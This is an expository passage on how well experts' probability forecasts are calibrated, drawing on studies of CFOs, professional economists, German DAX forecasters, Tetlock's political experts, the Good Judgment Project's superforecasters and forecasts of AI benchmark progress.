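The CFOs' poor calibration was avoidable, even though share prices are nearly impossible to predict. That unpredictability explains why nobody has much resolution, but good calibration required only a look at past returns. Between 1950 and 2018, a tenth of one-year returns were below −12.5% and a tenth were above 28.1%. A person with no forecasting skill could have quoted those two figures every quarter. That range is 40.6 points wide, but the CFOs' ranges averaged 14.3 points, and only 3.5% were as wide as the historical range.

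Shares are unpredictable, so being good at company finance doesn't make anyone good at predicting the S&P 500. This limits what the survey can show about competence. CFOs should know more about their own companies. Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. The project ranges looked far too narrow given how much the firms' returns on capital had varied in the past. This suggests overconfidence within the CFOs' own field, but the researchers didn't check how the projects turned out, so there is no hit rate.

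Promotion may also favour overconfident managers. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and then either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. If that is right, CFOs could be worse calibrated than their junior colleagues. The survey cannot test this because it had no comparison group of junior staff.

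### Crises and shared outcomes

A single bad year can make hundreds of forecasters wrong at once. None of the 280 CFOs who answered in the first quarter of 2008 gave a range low enough to include the crash that followed. Ben-David and colleagues found that CFOs lowered the bottom of their ranges in turbulent times, but not enough. However, crises do not explain the overall result. The hit rate was at most 59% even in the calmest quarters up to 2011, and its lowest average came after mid-2011, when there was no comparable crash.

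A more serious statistical problem is that CFOs surveyed in the same quarter are all forecasting the return over the same 12 months, and the periods in successive surveys overlap by nine months. The 14,800 forecasts therefore cover only about 16 separate years of outcomes.

Sixteen years are still enough to rule out bad luck as the reason for the low hit rate. In the extreme case, every CFO would give the same range, so in any year they would all be right or all be wrong. If they were well calibrated and the years were independent, the chance of five or fewer hits in 16 years would be about 1 in 30,000.

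The change over time is much less certain. Boutros and colleagues treat the fall in the hit rate after mid-2011 as statistically significant and suggest that CFOs became worse calibrated. But the later period contains only about six separate years. Six years would produce about 2.2 hits at the earlier rate of 37% and 1.4 at the later rate, a difference of less than one year's outcome.

The survey also has a low response rate, usually 5% to 8%. The executives who respond may differ from the rest, and they have little reason to spend long on the question.

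### What CFOs learn from a miss

Many CFOs answered repeatedly, so Boutros and colleagues could see how the CFOs reacted to their mistakes. In 4,643 cases, a CFO gave a range, saw the return a year later and then gave a new range. The return fell outside the original range in about 70% of these cases.

The average CFO widened the range by 2.0 points after a miss, from 12.3 to about 14.3, and narrowed it by 5.6 points after a hit. When the return had been above their range, CFOs extended the upper part more, and when it had been below, they extended the lower part more. They apparently remembered their forecasts and tried to correct them.

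The correction was far too small. By the hit-rate formula, widening a range from 12.3 to 14.3 points should raise the hit rate from about 28% to 32%. Only half of the CFOs who missed gave a wider range the next time. Their new ranges had a hit rate of 29%, compared with 19% for the CFOs who did not widen theirs.

CFOs also learned less from their misses with practice. Those who missed on their first response widened their next range by 3.0 points, but by the ninth response a miss led to essentially no widening. Boutros and colleagues also grouped CFOs by the average width of their first four ranges and compared their reactions to later misses. The CFOs with the narrowest early ranges, who most needed to learn, learned the least.

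| Average width of first four ranges | Widening after a later miss |
|---|---|
| Under 10 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 to 20 points | 1.5 points |
| Over 20 points | 7.4 points |

The figure for the first group could be zero. One CFO answered 44 times, more than anyone else, and began with a range 5 points wide. After 17 more forecasts, the running average of this CFO's ranges had reached 13 points, and it was still about 13 at the end.

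Even these modest figures may overstate how much CFOs learn. A narrow range is more likely to miss, and a CFO who gives an unusually narrow range one year will probably return to their usual width the next, whatever the market does. Before allowing for this regression to the mean, Boutros and colleagues estimated that CFOs who missed widened their ranges by 7.5 points relative to those who hit. After they allowed for it, the difference fell to 1.2 points, which was still statistically significant.

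### A Bayesian model of slow learning

Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with a model of a CFO who does not know how much returns vary. The CFO follows Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining an earlier belief with new evidence. In a simple version of the model, the CFO knows the average return and believes that the standard deviation is *s*. The CFO holds this belief as firmly as if it came from *n* years of data. When a new return lands *d* points from the average, the belief changes to

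new *s*² = (*n*·*s*² + *d*²)/(*n* + 1).

The range widens if *d* is larger than *s*, and it widens less when *n* is large. Suppose *s* is 5, which gives an 80% range 12.8 points wide, and the return is 17 points from the average. If *n* is 10, *s* rises to 7 and the range widens to 17.9 points. If *n* is 30, *s* rises only to 5.8 and the range widens to 14.8 points. That increase of 2.0 points is about the same as the average CFO's after a miss. Each new return also adds one to *n*, so later surprises have less effect.

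The model shows that someone who starts with a firm belief can reasonably be slow to learn from evidence. But it does not explain why the CFOs started with that belief. They would have found a standard deviation of about 17, not 5, in thirty years of real returns. The survey did not measure how firmly CFOs held their beliefs, so Boutros and colleagues inferred this from the narrow ranges themselves.

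The model also does not easily explain why learning stopped. In the example with *n* = 30, if every return is 17 points from the average, the third return widens the range by 1.4 points and the ninth still widens it by about 0.7. Boutros and colleagues acknowledge that CFOs in their model should eventually become well calibrated, and that even the actual CFOs with the longest records did not.

The order of hits and misses is another difficulty. CFOs who missed and then hit widened their ranges by 2.4 points overall, while those who hit and then missed narrowed theirs by 2.8 points. Boutros and colleagues attribute this to beliefs becoming firmer after the first outcome, but in the formula two given returns have the same combined effect in either order. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation, because CFOs who hit first had probably started with unusually wide ranges.

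### Economists and their probability bins

Professional economists forecast quantities much closer to their expertise. The Survey of Professional Forecasters began in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia has run it since 1990. Every quarter, economists who forecast for a living divide 100% probability among ranges, such as growth of 0% to 1% or 1% to 2%. In May 2024, they gave an average probability of 40% that one measure of US inflation would be between 2.5% and 2.9% that year.

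*Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) analysed 16,559 forecasts from the survey. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

Confidence in this analysis appears to mean the probability that an economist gave to the bin they considered most likely. Suppose an economist gives 50% to growth of 2% to 3%, 30% to the bin above and 20% to the bin below. Their confidence is 50%, and they are right if growth is between 2% and 3%. This is a fair test in principle, because a well-calibrated economist would be right on half of such forecasts. It is fair even with narrow bins, since an economist who finds it hard to choose between them can spread the probability more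 evenly. If we treat the forecasts as normal distributions centred on the most likely bin, the two averages imply that the economists believed their errors were about 40% as large as they really were. The figure for the CFOs was 32%.

Still, the test has some practical problems. It uses only one bin, so it ignores most of what the economists said about their uncertainty. The favourite bin may not contain their best guess. Earlier analyses found that economists' bins and their single-number forecasts do not always agree, as Clements (2025) notes in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*. The result also depends on which growth estimate counts as the right answer, because US statisticians revise their estimates for years. A study that goes back to 1968 also has to match each answer to the right target, because the survey's questions changed. Clements (2012), in *Subjective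 and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, reports that before mid-1981 the survey asked about output without adjusting for inflation, and that some early inflation questions referred to different years from the later ones.

*Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, 2024) reports that Campbell and Moore split their data in half and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves, to guard against chance patterns. They found little evidence that economists were too optimistic. More experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, which offset the gain in accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared experts with novices on percentage questions.

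The survey included no ordinary investors, so it does not test the Irish Times's suggestion that the gap between confidence and accuracy would be much bigger among them. In the earlier study of exchange rates, the professionals were no better calibrated than the amateurs.

### Forecasts a year ahead and a quarter ahead

An average over all the survey's forecasts combines very different tasks. Each economist forecasts growth and inflation for both the current year and the next. The horizon ranges from one quarter, for a current-year forecast made in the fourth quarter, to eight quarters, for a next-year forecast made in the first quarter.

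In *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, Marco Del Negro and two colleagues separated these horizons. Using forecasts from 1982 to 2022, they estimated a full probability distribution from the probabilities each economist assigned to the bins. They then divided each forecast's squared error by the variance of that distribution. The ratio should average one if economists are well calibrated and more than one if they are overconfident.

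For forecasts between one and two years ahead, the ratio was between two and four. Because it compares variances, a ratio of four means the errors were typically twice as large as the economists expected. By the hit-rate formula, their 80% ranges would then contain the truth about 48% of the time, compared with 64% for a ratio of two. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the estimated ratios were below one, so the economists were underconfident.

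The long-range estimates are uncertain because, as with the CFOs, everyone forecasts the same few outcomes, in this case only about 40 separate years. Del Negro's margins of error are wide. The ratio for growth was clearly above one only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead, and for inflation the margin of error included one at every horizon. The overall pattern remained when Del Negro excluded the Covid-19 period, but the amount of long-range overconfidence depended on that exclusion and on the method for turning bins into a distribution.

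Clements had found a similar pattern for output growth in forecasts for 1983 to 2010. In the last quarter of the year, a range of half a percentage point either side of the average forecast would have contained that year's growth about 95% of the time, but the economists' stated uncertainty implied a full point either side. For inflation, they expected errors about two and a half times as large as the actual ones.

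Clements explains why uncertainty should fall so sharply near the end of the year. Annual growth compares the average level of output in one year with the average in the year before, so it depends on seven successive quarterly growth rates. Their approximate weights are ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, with the largest on the first quarter of the year being forecast. By the fourth quarter, only that quarter's growth rate, with a weight of ¼, is still unknown. If quarterly growth rates are independent and equally variable, the typical error depends on the sum of the squared weights on the quarters still unknown.

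| Quarters ahead | Sum of squared weights still unknown | Typical error, compared with eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 44/16 | 100% |
| 6 | 43/16 | 99% |
| 4 | 30/16 | 83% |
| 3 | 14/16 | 56% |
| 2 | 5/16 | 34% |
| 1 | 1/16 | 15% |

The economists became more certain as the year went on, but by much less than this. Wide bins may explain part of the difference. An economist who is sure that growth will be between 2.4% and 2.6% can only put 100% on a bin covering 2% to 3%, so researchers have to guess how narrow the economist's own range was.

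The economists' stated uncertainty changed less with the forecast horizon than their actual errors did, as with the Denver weather forecasters. This also fits the hard–easy effect if we treat distant forecasts as the hard questions. The same economists were overconfident about next year and underconfident about the current quarter, so their general competence and temperament cannot explain which way they were wrong.

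These findings are difficult to reconcile with the amount of overconfidence Campbell and Moore reported. At Del Negro's long-range ratios, economists who were 53% sure of a bin would be right about 28% to 39% of the time, and they should do better at short range. But in Campbell and Moore's study, they were right only 23% of the time across all forecasts. The studies cover different periods and may have used different official estimates. Del Negro's analysis is a better guide to the amount of overconfidence because it separates forecasts by horizon and uses all the bins. Both analyses, and the earlier studies of US and European professional forecasters that Clements reviews, support the conclusion that economists are too sure of their long-range growth forecasts.

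### Knowing which forecasts are uncertain

Economists could be overconfident on average but still know which of their forecasts deserve more trust. In Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), Del Negro tested whether economists made larger errors when they expressed more uncertainty. The relationship has a value of one if forecasts with 50% more stated uncertainty tend to have 50% larger errors, and zero if stated uncertainty doesn't help predict the size of the error.

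For growth forecasts more than five quarters ahead, the estimates were small and not statistically different from zero. For those up to three quarters ahead, they were not statistically different from one. The inflation estimates were between 0.2 and 0.5 at the longer horizons and also rose towards one as the horizon shortened.

Shared outcomes could distort this test as well, because a recession increases everyone's errors at once. Del Negro therefore also compared economists who answered the same survey. When forecasting growth more than a year ahead, the more certain economists were no more accurate than the rest. Their certainty varied widely, with the most certain usually putting the standard deviation of next year's growth below one percentage point and the least certain often putting it above two. At short horizons, certainty was a better guide to accuracy, though still an imperfect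 one for growth.

Del Negro also followed the same economists over time and found that they could not foresee turbulent periods more than a year away. Once they were in such a period, their stated uncertainty rose appropriately.

### Trusting one's own analysis too much

Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, attribute some of these errors to economists' excessive trust in private information, meaning knowledge or conclusions that others don't have. They used the public information available to economists in the same survey to separate forecast changes made in response to public news from other changes. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, found that forecasters change their forecasts too much, and proposed a similar explanation, a model in which people overrate their own information.

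This could produce ranges that are too narrow. For example, suppose public data suggest that growth will be 2%, with an error variance of 1, and an economist's own analysis suggests 4%, with an error variance of 3. The best forecast gives the economist's analysis a weight of 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter, so it is 2.5%. But if the economist thinks the analysis is as reliable as the public data, they will give it a weight of a half and forecast 3%.

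This economist believes the combined forecast has an error variance of 0.5. The real variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1, the same as if the economist had ignored the private analysis. The economist's 80% ranges would contain the truth only 64% of the time. In this example, the private analysis contains useful information, but the economist trusts it too much, which cancels the gain in accuracy and causes overconfidence.

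Both papers infer overconfidence mainly from how economists revise their forecasts, which is less direct evidence about calibration than comparing stated probabilities with outcomes. Excessive trust in private information also does not explain why economists are underconfident at short horizons. Such trust may matter less there because public data already reveal most of the outcome. Consistent with this, Halperin and Mazlish found that average forecasts from 89 countries overreacted more at long horizons than at short ones, but their result concerns bias in average forecasts, not the calibration of individuals.

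### Are the more accurate forecasters better calibrated?

A survey of German finance professionals allows a more direct comparison of individual skill and calibration. Every month, the research institute ZEW asks them to forecast the DAX, an index of large German companies' shares, six months ahead and to give a 90% range. *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance* (Deaves, Lei and Schröder, 2015) uses more than 20,000 of these forecasts from 2003 to 2010 and divides the forecasters into thirds by the size of their errors.

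| Forecasters | Hit rate, at least 5 forecasts each | Hit rate, at least 30 forecasts each |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate third | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Middle third | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| Least accurate third | 47.4% | 48.8% |

The most accurate forecasters were slightly better calibrated, but even their hit rate was far below 90%. They also tended to give narrower ranges, which cancelled out much of the benefit of their accuracy. By the hit-rate formula, the most accurate third set ranges as if their errors were about 43% of their real size, compared with about 39% for the least accurate third.

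Even this small advantage may be partly luck. Deaves and colleagues used the same forecasts to rank people's accuracy and to measure their hit rates, so a few unlucky months could make someone look both less skilled and worse calibrated. Luck should matter less among people who had made at least 30 forecasts. In that group, the gap in hit rates between the top and bottom thirds shrank from 4.5 points to 3.2, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

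The hit rates also depend on how Deaves and colleagues converted the forecasts. To avoid overlapping outcomes, they turned each six-month forecast into a one-month forecast, assuming that the forecasters expected steady growth and that uncertainty increased with the square root of time. The forecasters never stated one-month ranges. If, like the US economists, they failed to adjust their uncertainty for the horizon, the one-month ranges they would have given might have been wider and their calibration better.

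## Political experts and forecasting tournaments

Finance executives and economists repeatedly forecast the same few quantities, so one crash or recession can make nearly all of them wrong at once. Political forecasters predict a wider variety of events, so their results over many elections, coups and treaties depend less on any single surprise. Political experts rarely state probabilities that anyone could check, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock persuaded several hundred of them to do so in a project that mainly tests the effect of political knowledge. He later helped to run a tournament that gave thousands of volunteers regular scores, which mainly tests the effect of practice and training in forecasting.

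### Specialists and informed outsiders

Tetlock collected forecasts from the mid-1980s until 2003 and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants averaged more than 12 years of experience and included political scientists, economists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They answered questions inside and outside their specialties. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. According to Collins in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10.

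Published accounts differ on the size of the study. A Medley of Potpourri's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives 82,361 probability estimates, while Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives some 28,000 predictions. The larger number is most likely a count of probabilities and the smaller one a count of answers, because each answer contained three probabilities and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450, or roughly 97 answers per expert.

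The experts were overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) puts the average overconfidence in Tetlock's study at 12 points. Overconfidence was over 20 points for long-range forecasts inside the experts' specialties and about 3 points for short-range forecasts outside them.

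Those last two figures differ in forecast horizon as well as field, so they do not show that specialist knowledge added 17 points of overconfidence. Economists were also more overconfident about distant outcomes than near ones.

It is fairer to compare specialists and outsiders on the same questions. Tetlock scored calibration and discrimination separately. According to Collins, neither years of experience nor working in one's own field distinguished better forecasters from worse ones. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that both groups overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, and that specialists did so more than outsiders. So specialists apparently discriminated no better than outsiders and were somewhat worse calibrated about change.

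However, the outsiders were professionals forecasting outside their specialty, and they probably followed the news about many of the countries involved. Berkeley undergraduates in the same study did far worse than the experts. Some knowledge of politics was therefore associated with much better forecasts, while further specialisation added little. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the returns to knowledge diminish "disconcertingly quickly".

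The study is best known for the claim that experts barely beat a chimpanzee choosing at random. The "chimp" was a rule that gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one-third. Exactly one outcome happens each time, so outcomes forecast at one-third happen one-third of the time. The rule is therefore perfectly calibrated, and no expert could beat it on calibration, but it has no discrimination. Experts could beat it overall only by discriminating well enough to make up for their overconfidence, and on average they narrowly did.

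The experts did worse than simple rules that assumed recent trends would continue, and much worse than formal statistical models. Still, Tetlock has rejected the conclusion that people should ignore experts. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called using his book to dismiss expert opinion on Brexit a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

### When knowledge helped and when it hurt

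Thinking style distinguished good forecasters from bad ones better than expertise did. Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big idea, while foxes combine many smaller ideas and look for flaws in each. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, the best foxes' forecasts explained 20% of the variation in outcomes, and the worst hedgehogs' forecasts explained less than 7%.

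Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own field. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that experts are likely to be badly wrong when they have very strong opinions, dislike ambiguity and predict the distant future.

One explanation is that a hedgehog who knows a country's history well can find more facts to support a favourite theory, while foxes may use the same facts to find exceptions. This fits Griffin and Tversky's view that people overrate strong-looking evidence. But Tetlock did not assign people to thinking styles, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible. The result also depends on a combination of style, field and horizon, and comparing many combinations is likely to produce some large differences by chance.

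The hedgehogs held many different political views, so their lower scores do not seem to come from events going against one ideology during the study period. Tetlock also adjusted the scores in their favour in several ways, such as giving partial credit for near misses, but only implausibly large adjustments eliminated the difference.

Foxes and hedgehogs also learned differently from their results. Tetlock asked some experts how likely an event would be if their view of the situation was right and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much the outcome should change their confidence in their own view. Hedgehogs made 80% of the required change when their forecasts succeeded but 19% when their forecasts failed, while foxes made 60% and 59%.

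Feedback can make a hedgehog's calibration worse. If each result should move a person's confidence by 30 points, a hedgehog gains 24 points after a success and loses about 6 after a failure, so a hedgehog who is right half the time becomes steadily more certain. A fox moves about 18 points in either direction. Memory adds to the problem, since many experts recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had, much as the lawyers misremembered their goals.

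Open-mindedness could also lead experts to overestimate probabilities. In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up, and their probabilities for the possible answers correctly added up to 100%. When he divided the question into detailed scenarios involving separatist election victories, referendum results and economic downturns, the probabilities added up to 158% on average, and to 209% among foxes. LeCompte reports that this inflation was greater for experts than for outsiders. People who know more about a country can more easily imagine how each scenario might happen, and foxes seem readier to take them all seriously.

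### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock also asked a few participants for much longer-range forecasts, which he could score only decades later. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts of which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which would change their borders or lose territory to secession. Thirteen people answered the nuclear questions in 1988, and 34 answered both sets in 1997. Each gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

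Specialists were people who said they had worked or published on the topic. There were 15 on nuclear weapons and 9 on borders. The table uses Murphy's three parts of the Brier score, averaged over all horizons.

| Topic and group | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.002 | 0.046 | 0.078 | 0.034 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
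| Borders: specialists | 0.002 | 0.033 | 0.128 | 0.097 |
| Borders: others | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.128 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists had twice the resolution of the others, but almost the same calibration. A reliability term of 0.002 or 0.003 means that stated probabilities were typically off by about five points. On borders, specialists had no reliable advantage in resolution or calibration. Where expertise helped, it made people better at telling risky countries from safe ones, but made little difference to whether their probabilities were right on average.

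Calibration was good partly because of the subject. Most countries do not acquire nuclear weapons, and 65% of forecasts were zero. But the subject did not guarantee good calibration, since answering zero every time would have given a reliability term of about 0.007 on nuclear weapons and 0.023 on borders.

When nuclear specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. The specialists overestimated nuclear proliferation less than the non-specialists did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate dangers that made their own field look important.

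The evidence for the specialists' advantage is much weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries on the list that became declared nuclear powers, and India and Pakistan did so in the same year, with Pakistan's tests following India's. Tetlock and colleagues found a statistically significant difference by comparing 126 combinations of country, year of survey and horizon, but many of these shared an outcome. If Pakistan tests a weapon within 5 years, it has also done so within 10 and 25. The specialists may have understood proliferation better, or they may have just been right about a few countries.

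### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, began a forecasting tournament among five research teams. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Moore and colleagues analysed three years of its data, comprising 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. IARPA chose questions that would usually resolve within a year and avoided those whose answers seemed obvious. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

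The project gave its volunteers most of what earlier research suggested would help. They had to divide 100% among all possible outcomes instead of considering only the one they expected. They could revise their forecasts at any time and regularly saw their Brier scores. Moore and colleagues measured confidence as the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they considered most likely.

Average confidence was 65.4%, and the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time. This overconfidence of about two points is much smaller than the 12 points in Tetlock's earlier study, although the questions, time horizons and participants differed.

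The volunteers were much less reliable when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total and came true only 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. If every forecast counts equally, the claims of certainty account for about 1.2 points of overconfidence, more than half of the overall overconfidence. As with Keren's amateur bridge players, the errors were concentrated at the top of the scale. They were largest soon after a question opened, when there was the most time for something unexpected to happen.

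The forecasts covered only 344 questions, so luck in how these turned out could move the average hit rate by up to five points in either direction, however many people took part. The data are therefore consistent with both perfect calibration and overconfidence of several points. The match between the volunteers' confidence and their hit rates is better evidence of good calibration than their Brier score of 0.14 in the last week of each question. Moore and colleagues treat that score as a sign of good calibration because it is close to the average of 0.13 for weather forecasters' next-day rain forecasts, but many political questions are nearly settled in their last week, which makes a low score easier to get.

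### An hour of training

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. This makes it possible to separate the effects of training and teamwork from differences between participants.

The training took about an hour. It taught people to start with how often similar events had happened before, to average several opinions, to use statistical models where they could, and to avoid both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a test in which they stated their confidence and then saw how accurate they had been, but no material about particular countries.

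| Group | Confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training and teamwork reduced overconfidence in different ways. Among people working alone, training lowered confidence by 1.4 points and raised the hit rate by 0.8. Among those without training, teamwork raised the hit rate by 2.2 points but also raised confidence by 0.9, which cancelled part of the benefit. Whether knowledge improves calibration likewise depends on whether it raises accuracy more than confidence.

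All four groups forecast from the same list of questions, so luck in the outcomes affects these comparisons less than it affects the overall average. The effect of teamwork on calibration is still uncertain, because untrained teams did not differ reliably from any other group in overconfidence. Training reliably reduced overconfidence among people working alone. The advantage of training lasted all year.

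People may have learned only to report slightly lower confidence, as Fischhoff feared of such training in general. That could easily produce the 1.4-point drop in confidence. But accuracy also improved a little, which suggests that some people learned to choose better, perhaps by looking up how often similar events had happened. Moore and colleagues could not tell which part of the training worked, or how much its effect depended on the feedback that followed.

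### Experience and self-rated expertise

People who had taken part for two or three years were no better calibrated than those in their first year. Participants were well calibrated from the start, so they had little room to improve, and accumulated feedback cannot explain most of their good calibration. The way the project asked for forecasts and the kind of people it attracted may have mattered more.

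Volunteers did respond well to new information about a question. As the question's closing date approached, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. In Oskamp's study, by contrast, confidence rose much faster than accuracy as people read more about one patient. News about an approaching election is usually relevant to the result, and the passage of time is informative too, since a government is less likely to fall within one week than within six months.

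For each question, forecasters also rated their own expertise on a five-point scale. These ratings had little relation to accuracy, Brier score or calibration. Knowing more about a topic may not have helped, or people may have been poor judges of how much they knew. In the second year, forecasters placed themselves in one of five equal groups relative to others answering the same question. The average should have been 3 but was 2.44, so people underrated themselves. In the third year, they rated their confidence in the forecast instead of their expertise.

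Moore and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to notice that their own knowledge of a question has grown over the past month than to judge whether they know more than a stranger. If so, self-ratings would hide real differences in knowledge between people. It would have been better to give everyone an exam on Greek politics before asking whether Greece would leave the euro.

The project also did not recruit recognised specialists on its questions. Its members had a median age of 35, 83% were men, and 26% had doctorates. They volunteered, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts for $150 or $250 a year. They could also choose which questions to answer, and the average person answered 65 of the 344. Anyone who skipped a question received the median score of their group or team, so they had reason to answer only when they expected to do better. The forecasts therefore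 came disproportionately from motivated people answering questions they felt able to judge. Specialists working under the same rules might have been as well calibrated or better.

### Superforecasters

Each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams. Moore and colleagues excluded the superforecasters' forecasts from the calibration results for the second and third years, so the good overall figures do not depend on them.

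Accuracy and calibration did rise together in this group. The project's researchers found that putting top forecasters in elite teams improved both calibration and resolution. But part of the association follows from how the project chose these forecasters. Good calibration and good resolution both lower the Brier score, so selecting people with low scores favours those who have both. It also favours people who were lucky. Regression to the mean should therefore have made the group less accurate the following year, but it became more accurate. This suggests real skill, although the forecasters also had better teammates by then.

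*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) reports that superforecasters scored higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests and were more open-minded. They updated their forecasts more often and made finer distinctions between probabilities. They came from fields such as law, pharmacy and computer science, and none was a specialist in every subject the questions covered. The best forecasters also scored higher on political knowledge, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Their skill is therefore evidence about people with broad knowledge and careful habits, but little evidence about deep expertise in one subject.

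Mellers and colleagues tested whether forecasting skill carries over to other tasks. In two online surveys, superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the tournament and undergraduates interpreted phrases such as "almost certain" and solved reasoning problems. One problem described 1,000 people, 10 of whom had HIV. All 10 tested positive, as did 40 people without HIV. A person with a positive result therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of having HIV. Among superforecasters, 78% answered correctly, compared with 49% of the other forecasters and 44% of undergraduates.

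Superforecasters did best on all five problems of this kind. They also drew larger distinctions between phrases such as "almost impossible" and "almost certain", and took each phrase to cover a narrower range of probabilities. However, superforecasters who got a reasoning problem wrong were usually about as far from the right answer as everyone else who got it wrong. Superforecasters as a group were more likely to know or use Bayes' rule, but their intuition was no better when they did not use it.

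None of these tasks measured calibration, so the study shows that good forecasters tend to reason well about probability elsewhere, but not whether a superforecaster who is 80% sure about medicine or company profits is right 80% of the time. The superforecasters' advantage is also hard to explain, because the forecasters they were compared with had received no training and worked alone. Superforecasters may have learned Bayes' rule from their teams instead of already knowing it. The earlier finding that meteorologists were no better calibrated than students on general knowledge is a reason for caution, although superforecasters had practised on a much wider range of questions than meteorologists do.

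### Forecasts of AI progress

Karger, Tetlock and colleagues (2025) reported the first results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists made forecasts in 2022 and tried to persuade each other. The main questions were about catastrophes over the rest of the century, but both groups also forecast progress over the next few years in AI, a fast-moving technical field.

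The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the early questions in 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts' forecast was better, but both groups had thought this very unlikely.

Both groups also underestimated progress on the tournament's other questions about AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Superforecasters underestimated it by more than the domain experts did.

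Specialist knowledge therefore seems to have improved accuracy on these questions, and general forecasting skill did not make up for the lack of it. The evidence on calibration is weaker. Even the 2.3% forecast does not prove miscalibration by itself, since events with that probability should happen about once in 43 cases.

Adding more questions helps less than it seems to, because AI forecasts are linked. Better models raise scores on many tests at once, and they also attract customers and investment. If *n* questions each have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they provide about as much information about the average hit rate as

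*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent questions. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. A well-calibrated forecaster could miss most of the 20 because of one unusually fast year. In the extreme case where all the answers depend on the same thing, someone who gives perfectly calibrated 90% ranges will be right about everything nine times in ten and wrong about everything the rest of the time.

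Linked questions can still show which group did better, because everyone faces the same surprise. But they may favour people who always expect that kind of surprise. An AI expert who habitually predicts rapid progress will look skilled when progress is fast and foolish when it is slow. Tetlock and colleagues use forecasts about nuclear war to illustrate the problem. In 1997, their nuclear specialists put the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years at 5%, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened, they would have scored worse with the same forecasts.

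Errors that persisted after forecasters had a chance to correct them would be stronger evidence of miscalibration. If the same people made new forecasts after seeing how fast AI had advanced, and again underestimated its progress, they would probably have adjusted too little, like the CFOs who widened their ranges by only two points after a miss.

Researchers could learn more about expertise by checking whether AI specialists correctly predicted which abilities would improve fastest. General acceleration makes everyone's forecasts too low, but it doesn't help anyone rank mathematics above robotics or revenue above electricity use. A specialist who got these rankings right would have better resolution even if every probability was too low.

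## Ranges and probabilities issued by institutions

When intelligence agencies, central banks and scientific bodies produce forecasts, a manager changes an analyst's draft, or a committee or a formula combines the views of several experts. Each of these steps can change calibration even if nobody learns anything new, so an institution may be better or worse calibrated than the experts it employs.

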